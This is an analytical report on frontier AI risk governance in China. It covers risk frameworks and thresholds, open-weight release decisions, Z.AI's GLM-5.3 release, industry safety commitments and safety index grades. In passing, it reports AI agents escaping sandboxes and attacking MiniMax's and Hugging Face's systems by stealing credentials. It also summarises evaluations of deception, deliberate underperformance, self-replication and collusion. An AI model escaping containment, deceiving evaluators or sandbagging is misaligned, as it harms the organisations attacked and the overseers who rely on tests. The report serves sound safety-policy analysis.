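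The pass rate does not account for severity, and a larger sample would not change that. It counts an insulting joke about an old man and working instructions for spreading a disease as one failure each. A company can tolerate an occasional joke of that kind, but a single set of instructions could cause a catastrophe if it reached the wrong person. The standard's list of 31 risks does not specifically include help with weapons, hacking or loss of control. An assessor could put weapon instructions under the catch-all item for other content that the law prohibits, but the company would not have to write any questions about them.

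Content tests can overstate the safety of AI agents because they examine what an agent writes, and agents can also do harm through their actions. In early 2026 CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. *AI Safety in China* reports that the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

M4 escaped its sandbox while MiniMax was still testing it, which shows another gap. The pre-launch assessment is meant to protect the public from a service, so a company could in principle complete it after a model has already caused trouble inside the company. A developer worried about this has to test a new model for dangerous abilities before giving it access to the company's own systems.

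### Tests for severe risks

Chinese developers have a detailed domestic guide to this kind of testing, although no company wrote it. Shanghai AI Lab, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework divides the work into six stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts them for models that anyone can download. For a new model, the stages are roughly as follows.

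1. **Risk identification.** The developer works out how the model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. **Risk thresholds.** It decides which outcomes it would never accept and which warning signs would call for stronger safeguards.
3. **Risk analysis.** It estimates the model's likely abilities before building it, tests the finished model before release and keeps watching for problems afterwards.
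4. **Risk evaluation.** It compares the results with the thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. **Risk mitigation.** It reduces the risk, perhaps by removing dangerous training data or limiting who can use the model.
6. **Risk governance.** It settles who inside the company is responsible and what outsiders will be able to check.

The thresholds are the most distinctive part. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning sign that calls for stronger safety and security measures. Version 2.0 sets red lines for hacking, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers nearly the same four risks, but groups chemical threats with biological ones.

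One of the first version's red lines for biology, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This describes a change in what people can do, so a company has to assess whether someone who previously lacked the skill to obtain or spread a dangerous microbe could now succeed with the model's help. Searching the model's answers for forbidden words can't establish that. A model that corrects a beginner's failed experiments might have crossed the line, while one that recites facts from a textbook probably hasn't.

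The framework breaks the question into three parts: the deployment environment (where and under what controls the model runs), the threat source (who or what might cause the harm), and the enabling capability (the skill that would make the harm possible). A model with strong biology skills poses less risk in a closed laboratory with a few known users than on a public website with anonymous ones, so the same test score can justify different safeguards.

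For the capability part, the first version of the framework recommended benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills. These are easy to run and repeat, but a model can do well on them and still be far from crossing the red line, because answering questions correctly is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. A low score is reassuring if the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, but a high score mainly means that the company needs a more realistic test.

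### The first version in use

In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models. Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and the other ten from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Thirteen were open-weight. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the team could look for a link between size and risk. The team also included ordinary and reasoning models to see whether better reasoning brought new dangers.

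The researchers sorted the results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | Green for all models |
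| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Yellow for most |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in a test | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
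| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow the assigned one | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to another machine without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | None assigned |

No model reached the red zone. Shanghai AI Lab did not assign a zone for collusion because that risk depends on how agents interact as well as on what one model can do. The lab also found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion, though all of them stayed in the green zone for hacking.

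The biological result is the hardest to use because the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. They wrote that they would need to study in more detail how an attacker might proceed before claiming more. A cautious company would treat such a model as yellow until it knew more, but a company in a hurry could point out that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. The framework would be more useful if it required the cautious approach.

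The results for deception are also less solid than those for hacking. The outcome of a hacking test is clear because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. To call an answer deceptive, a tester has to show that it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. A model could also deliberately do badly in tests, which would make its scores in the other areas too low. The yellow results for some reasoning models therefore cast a little doubt on the green ones.

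These zones describe models available by July 10, 2025, and are badly out of date for hacking. Z.AI and MiniMax have since warned about the hacking abilities of their own models, and M4's attack on MiniMax's systems would be hard to reconcile with a green rating. The Shanghai team had already made its tests harder by February 2026. Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult hacking scenarios and a set-up in which one side attacks software while the other repairs it automatically. Companies would have to update their own tests at least as often, because models soon pass tests that they all once failed.

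The 2025 report also came from a research institute testing finished models, and it included nothing from Z.AI, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. It shows that the method works on Chinese models but not that Chinese companies use it. Three Z.AI employees helped write the companion framework for open-weight models, which is the best evidence of interest from a developer. That framework keeps the same red and yellow lines but calls for earlier warnings, because a company cannot take back weights it has published.

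Chinese authorities have also started to pay more attention to severe risks. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But *AI Safety in China* noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In September, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI had begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. It includes a separate risk framework for agents and principles for grading risks.

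Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go further and require tests for catastrophic risks, and want developers to maintain frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. They take the precise figures in the content standard as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to set such requirements. That seems too optimistic, because the existing figures measure the share of acceptable answers, and regulators would need a different kind of threshold for a model's ability to hack a power grid or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

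Their argument for deciding in advance is stronger. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always find a reason why its new model falls just below it, especially if the launch date is fixed and a competitor has just released a better model. The World Internet Conference report also recommends setting thresholds beforehand where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 would have to state before testing which hacking results would delay the release and what it would have to fix before release.

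## How publishing a model's weights changes the assessment

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can take the model offline and repair it, and every customer then uses the repaired version. If the company has published the weights, it can still release a repaired version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by scientists from many countries, points out that nobody can recall all the existing copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. A company that is unsure about a model therefore has good reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later.

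### The safeguards that disappear

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor their requests for abuse, filter the model's answers and ban accounts. None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the requests never reach the developer. The developer also can't reliably label a downloaded copy's output. A closed service can add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, but someone running the model on their own machine can turn the watermark off.

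The main safeguard left is safety training, which is built into the weights. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models describes this training as fragile. A small amount of further training can undo it, and a business that retrains a model on harmless data can weaken it by accident. Developers can publish a separate filter with the weights. The filter helps honest users avoid mistakes, but a criminal will leave it out.

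Removing dangerous material from the training data works better than patching a model afterwards, because a model can't recall what it never learned. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained from the start on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than patched models and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Moonshot relied on the same idea for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a model that can search the web may find the missing information there. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer probably can't remove everything relevant to hacking without making the model worse at programming.

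### How the framework sets its thresholds

Concordia AI and Z.AI published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework in November 2026. It covers only open-weight models that come close to the frontier in a dangerous field. It supplements the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 with a way to judge how much more cautious a developer should be before publishing weights.

The developer considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, as it would for a closed model, but publication changes all three. A developer controls the conditions under which its closed model runs. People may connect a published model to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, or run it without supervision, and the developer won't know.

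Publishing a model's weights also greatly widens the range of threat sources. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organizations with resources close to the original developer's. Few people can retrain the largest open models, which offers some protection. But a single professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered version for everyone else. Users without the machines to run it could pay a careless hosting company to run it for them.

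A developer can judge a closed model's enabling capability by testing the service as customers receive it, with its filters and monitoring. For an open model, the developer has to estimate the highest capability a well-resourced group could reach by retraining the weights.

The framework weighs these three against societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. For example, a criminal will find it harder to use a model's advice to make a harmful microbe if companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences. Open weights can increase resilience when defenders use them to find and fix security flaws. A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year, once defences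 have improved.

The threshold for an open model is lower than for a closed one because an open model has fewer safeguards against misuse. A closed model can be quite good at hacking and still pose an acceptable risk if its developer reliably notices and stops abusive customers, but an open model with the same skill may pose an unacceptable risk.

Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same model. A company could also count the same danger twice if it tested a retrained model and then applied a threshold that already allowed for retraining.

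### The worst case and the added risk

Ordinary tests show only the minimum that an attacker could get a published model to do. The framework therefore calls for tampering tests, in which the developer modifies its own model as an attacker would and measures what it can then do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI ran before publishing its gpt-oss model. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It used tasks related to creating biological threats, for which the model had web access, and exercises from security competitions. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Publishing gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models. These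 results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

This kind of test is much more informative than questioning the finished model, but its result depends on the testers' skill. An attacker with better training methods or newer tools might get more out of the same weights.

Comparing an open model with those people can already use measures its marginal risk, which is how much its release raises or lowers a risk. If a free model with the same abilities already exists, publishing another adds little risk. Tse and colleagues want the most thorough tests, including an outside audit, for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones. They recommend standardized tests for a model that equals the best closed ones and only a simpler evaluation for one well behind them.

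Judging each release by its marginal risk can make a long series of releases look safer than it is. If each of six models raised the number of successful attacks by 10 percent compared with the one before, each increase might seem tolerable, but after the sixth the number would be 77 percent higher than at the start (1.1^6 ≈ 1.77). Tse and colleagues recognize the problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

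### What each zone permits

After the tests, the developer places the model in the green, yellow or red zone, as in the general framework, but with conditions adapted to open weights.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows up reports of harm |
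| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the sites that host the model | Restricts access or opens it in stages, for example through an API or to approved researchers |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspends or postpones the release until it has reassessed the model |

Publication matters most in the yellow zone. A company can run a closed yellow-zone model with customer checks and filters, but these precautions end when it publishes the weights. The framework leaves unclear whether a staged release may end in full publication while the model is still in the yellow zone, or whether the developer must first reduce the risk to green.

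If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer has to rely on others, such as the sites that distribute copies, to limit the damage, and they may not be able to. Casper and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. Testing thousands of altered models for hidden dangers would also take a lot of computing power.

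### One model assessed twice

Suppose a company tests the hacking ability of its model, Heron, on 100 simulated break-ins. Before testing, the company decides that a closed service enters the yellow zone at 40 successes and an open model at 25. These numbers are invented, because the framework contains none.

| Step | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use Heron | Registered customers whom the company monitors | Anyone |
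| Start of the yellow zone | 40 successes | 25 successes |
| Heron as users receive it | 12 successes, with a filter | 18 successes, without the filter |
| Heron after testers remove its safeguards and train it to hack | Not part of this assessment | 46 successes |
| Best existing open model after the same treatment | Not part of this assessment | 20 successes |
| Zone | Green | Yellow |
| Decision | Launch | Hold back the weights |

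The worst-case test changes the decision. The lower threshold alone would not have stopped the release, since Heron solves only 18 tasks without its filter. The altered version solves 46, which would put it in the yellow zone even by the standard for a closed service. The comparison with the best existing open model then shows that publishing the weights would give attackers something new.

The company could launch Heron as a closed service, let approved researchers study it, and train a new version on filtered data. If the new version solved only 22 tasks after tampering, the company could publish its weights. The company would still have to keep the original weights secure, because a thief would get the version that can solve 46 tasks.

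If a competitor meanwhile published a model that scored 44, Heron's marginal risk would fall from 26 tasks to two. The company would then have a much stronger argument for publishing the original version, although that version would be as dangerous as before.

### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

The framework covers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than closed release does. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. They kept Framework 2.0's red line for loss of control, so a model that crosses it should still not be published. But the framework has no guidance on whether developers should be more cautious about this risk with an open model.

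The reason is defensible but weak, because developers can't see what happens to downloaded copies and would have trouble collecting the missing evidence. Open and closed models might also be expected to differ, because a company can switch off a closed model everywhere at once, while every operator of an open model has to stop their own copy. On the other hand, open weights let outside researchers look for deceptive behavior inside a model. DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights, included loss of control in its own policy a few weeks later.

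### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already tried a staged release in August 2026, with GLM-5.3. That model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training. Axios reported that Z.AI deliberately had it practice finding security flaws. Even so, the company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that this ability had developed "faster than we expected".

The card includes scores for older open models and for American closed ones, which make it possible to estimate the marginal risk.

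| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 | Best American model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, exploiting flaws (percent) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, exploiting flaws (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

Comparing GLM-5.3 with other open models is probably a better guide to the risk it adds than comparing it with the American models. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a criminal who couldn't register would have had to use something like Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. GLM-5.3 looks fairly harmless next to the American models, since it only equaled them at finding flaws and was far behind at exploiting them, but it solved almost twice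 as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3.

Z.AI published the weights on the evening of August 28, after the two-week delay it had announced on August 14, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and opened the API, and finally it released the weights. It is unclear how much of a head start the partners had, since SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use GLM-5.3 before the weights were published. The partners may have begun before the announcement, or Z.AI may have restricted hacking in the subscribers' version.

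The license gives Z.AI a little control after publication. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.AI security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted model. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how it works, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on the license. The requirement could make the largest cloud companies more careful, but it doesn't cover smaller hosts, and criminals will ignore it. It may also have a commercial purpose, since those companies would compete with Z.AI's own API.

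Outsiders still don't know what the safety evaluation found. The model card gives scores for programming and hacking but no results from safety tests. The published accounts don't name the partners or say whether they tried removing the safeguards, what result would have stopped the release, or whether Z.AI changed the model during the two weeks. Tse and colleagues write that the weights came out only after the evaluations were complete, but they cite Z.AI's post of August 14, which could only have described a plan. The framework's three Z.AI authors may know more, but readers can't check.

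Before the evaluation was over, Z.AI also announced how long the delay would last. It could have extended the delay, but a two-week timetable suggests that it did not expect to find a serious problem. The delay was still a real concession from a company that markets itself on openness. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.AI had promised "radical openness" in June, after Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend two models.

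Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he had a commercial reason to say this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because in the British and American test Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on a target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's result is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which did much better on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

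### The case for open weights

The strongest practical example in favor of open weights involves GLM-5.3's predecessor. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions against the site's systems.

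Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first asked leading closed models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

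Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described the episode to the UN Security Council by video on September 23, 2026, at a meeting that France convened. He argued that the greatest danger is an unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also called for stronger global standards on incidents, including a duty to share the full record of what an AI agent did.

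Other people drew different lessons from the case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Chinese experts took the case as evidence against technology barriers, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Hugging Face wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommended that, before an attack, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves.

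Defenders who run a model on their own machines also can't lose access to it through a political decision. The American order in June cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's two models. Foreign governments and companies that had relied on them would have had good reason to keep an open model in reserve.

Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and study how a model works internally. They also help people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. These benefits matter for talks between governments because a foreign laboratory can test the weights of a Chinese model without permission from the company or Beijing.

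### The objections

Attackers can use the same models as defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as comparable American models, and that two security firms found it roughly equal to leading models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In August, the security company Dream reported that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

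The Hugging Face case supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 helped the company read its logs, which takes less hacking skill than planning a break-in. Hugging Face used a model that was already public, so the case doesn't show a need to publish the weights of a model better at hacking, such as GLM-5.3. Developers that keep their weights private could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though the teams would then have to send sensitive data to another company.

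Delangue has also argued that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. In his example, a hiring tool should obey employment law whatever model it runs on. The Next Web calls the argument self-serving, since Hugging Face distributes the models he doesn't want governments to regulate. The argument is persuasive for hiring tools, whose owners regulators can find and penalize, but much less so for criminal hackers, whom the police may never find. Supporters of regulating models have commercial interests too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that the extensive testing OpenAI and Anthropic want is easiest for a few well-funded companies.

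The case for publishing a model's weights is stronger when the risk is hacking than when it is biological weapons. A defender can use an open model to find a flaw in a program and send out a fix, sometimes within days. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly, and screening DNA orders protects people only if nearly every supplier does it. A developer should therefore have much stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model that could help make a biological weapon.

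*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, recommends deciding how far to open each model based on its demonstrated safety and the circumstances of its release. This seems the most sensible approach, and Concordia AI and Z.AI have worked it out in more detail. Competition makes it hard to sustain. If one company delays a model and a rival publishes an equally dangerous one, the first company loses customers without preventing the harm. It can then truthfully say that releasing its own model would add little risk, because the rival's is already available.

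## What companies have promised and published, and what outside tests find

A company that holds back a dangerous model loses less business if its rivals have promised to do the same. Chinese developers have signed two sets of safety promises. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, require a company to stop work on a model it can't make safe enough, but only three Chinese companies are known to have signed them. A Chinese set from December 2024 has many more Chinese signatories but doesn't require them to stop work on such a model.

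### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) originally listed 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese developer among them.

A signatory agrees to assess the risks of its models at every stage, from development to use. It must publish a safety framework that sets the thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" and explains how it will stay below them. If its precautions can't keep a risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the companies agreed to release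 details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so a careless company could set them too high to matter. But once a company publishes its thresholds, outsiders can object to them before it has a model that comes close to reaching them.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the commitments on February 7, 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025). The French summit began three days later, leaving them almost no time to meet the deadline. Other Chinese companies may also have been interested. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the people behind the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had still not signed by November 2025.

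AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still listed Z.AI among the companies without a published safety framework, well over a year after the deadline.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.AI's framework as published and partly in use, but by mid-2026 Z.AI had published nothing that the institute accepted as a framework. The institute may have relied on Z.AI's description of its work in 2025, or it may have since raised its standard for what counts as a framework. DeepSeek, which never signed, came closer to the Seoul model with the risk policy it published in December 2026.

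American companies have kept their promise to publish better than their promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company deciding whether to sign could reasonably ask how far the earlier signatories still consider themselves bound to stop.

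### The Chinese commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published its own set, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, in December 2024. The 17 companies that signed include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.AI and MiniMax. ByteDance took part through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot is the only major developer that did not sign, either then or when five more companies joined later.

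The alliance asks for six things, most of which have some counterpart in the Seoul text.

| Subject | What the Chinese signatories promise | Closest Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Appoint a safety leader and team; set risk baselines; take suitable precautions with open-source releases | Set up accountable governance with enough resources; publish thresholds for intolerable risk |
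| 2. Testing | Have specialists attack each model before release or update; test its reliability in fields such as health care and finance | Test for severe and new threats, using the company's own staff and outsiders |
| 3. Data | Detect training data that someone has planted to corrupt the model; encrypt business data and restrict access | Nothing as detailed |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; stage regular break-ins; prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders |
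| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Report abilities and limits; publish a safety framework |
| 6. Research | Study risks in new uses such as agents and robots; share the findings | Keep investing in safety evaluation |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the promises are similar and some of the wording is identical. The Chinese text is stronger on everyday security. It also mentions open-source releases, which matter more to its signatories than to most of those who signed the Seoul text, but it lets each company decide which precautions are suitable.

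The text is much weaker on severe harm. The testing commitment prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A company could test all of that thoroughly without finding out whether its model helps people make weapons. The text comes closest to addressing loss of control in the sixth commitment, which mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots as a subject for research.

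The biggest difference concerns thresholds. Chinese signatories promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", but they don't have to publish them, connect them to severe harm or take any specific action when a model falls short. If a company found that its new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous microbe, and no safeguard reliably prevented this, the Seoul commitments would require it not to deploy the model. The Chinese commitments would allow it to deploy the model with a public warning in the documentation, unless a regulator stopped it.

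Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after a crackdown. That explanation seems plausible for 2024, but it is less convincing now that DeepSeek has made the release of some future models depend on a safety assessment, apparently without objection from Beijing.

Both sets of commitments are voluntary, but the Chinese set may influence companies more than a voluntary text would in the United States. The industry ministry guides the alliance, so a company that openly ignored its promises would risk annoying the ministry.

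### The 2025 update and DeepSeek's missing signature

On July 26, 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute released an expanded text at the Shanghai AI conference. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost word for word.

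The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk situations. It no longer mentions agents or robots. Concordia AI pointed out that the text doesn't define which frontier risks it covers, so a company can't tell whether it must assess biological weapons, hacking or something else. The update also adds no thresholds or duty to stop.

In a new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, the companies promise to participate actively in global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This is the promise most relevant to talks between governments.

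The update led to a dispute about DeepSeek. The AI Frontiers article described the company as conspicuously absent from a "second round" of commitments, which some readers took as a refusal to sign. A reply called the description highly misleading. It argued that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies would not have signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the original commitments.

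CnAISDA's members, mainly universities and research institutes, launched the text and call it a set of commitments and a code of conduct. It contains no timetable or list of tasks, so the reply is wrong about what kind of text it is. The critics' inference doesn't hold either, because the published text has no list of company signatories from which DeepSeek could be missing.

The confusion probably arose because a website run by CAICT and the AIIA showed five additional signatories around the time the new text was released. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the network equipment maker ZTE. A reader could easily conclude that companies had been asked to sign again. But CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts all 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 commitments and describes the July text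 separately. DeepSeek had signed the original commitments seven months earlier, so its absence from the five new names is not evidence about its willingness to make promises.

It is harder to confirm that DeepSeek disclosed what it had done. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), 18 of the 22 signatories took part in the disclosures, which the alliance released on July 18, eight days before the new text. The firm names only Alibaba and Baidu among them.

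It is also unclear whether the seventh commitment binds any company. When CAICT announced the new version, it promised to work with "signatory companies" to put the text into practice, so it may expect everyone who signed the first version to follow the second. A foreign government that wanted Chinese developers at a meeting could cite the seventh commitment, but would be wise to ask each company whether it accepts the commitment.

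### What the signatories disclosed

The July 2025 disclosures list 43 practices, which the alliance sorted under 20 labels such as red-team testing (simulated attacks on a model) and emergency response. Concordia AI found the descriptions fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices. The disclosures show that signatories have safety teams, but not how many people work in them or whether a team has ever delayed a model's release.

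CAICT's report gives some idea of where Chinese companies have the most work to show. iFlytek, a speech and language company, audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into the platform. Tencent's security researchers built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software for weaknesses. China Mobile, a telephone company, has written internal guidance on AI risks. This work is useful because a hacker who gets into a training platform could steal or corrupt a model.

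The report's examples on severe risks come from foreign companies. It cites OpenAI for thresholds in fields such as hacking and biological weapons. Its sources for ways to catch a model that behaves well only during tests are Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deceptive AI. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and thanked Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for their help with the report. If the signatories had told CAICT about their own comparable work, it would probably have used that instead.

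According to the same report, companies share little information with each other about flaws, incidents and defenses, so a company that runs into a problem usually can't find out how others solved it. They also have no common procedure for reporting and fixing a risk. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore depend on reports that Chinese companies don't yet routinely share within China.

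Nobody has publicly checked the 43 practices. CAICT suggests using tests, controlled trials and outside partners to verify what companies disclose. Some promises would be easy to check. For instance, an examiner could ask to see the results of a red-team test and the changes that followed. It would be much harder to establish whether a safety leader can overrule a product manager a week before launch.

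### The scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, like American school grades.

| Area | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | C+ |
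| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |

The Chinese companies did badly, but so did some Western ones. Elon Musk's xAI scored below Z.AI and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. Z.AI and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition.

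The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. One of them, Yi Zeng, is a professor in Beijing who heads an AI safety institute there. The experts decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed about DeepSeek or one of them pulled its score down.

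The method mainly rewards companies for publishing things. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that simply discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies report. This probably hurts the Chinese companies most. The index gives Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations: publish a safety framework, do more than follow regulations and create a whistleblower policy. The recommendations for xAI and Meta address specific failings, which suggests that the reviewers had much less information about the Chinese companies.

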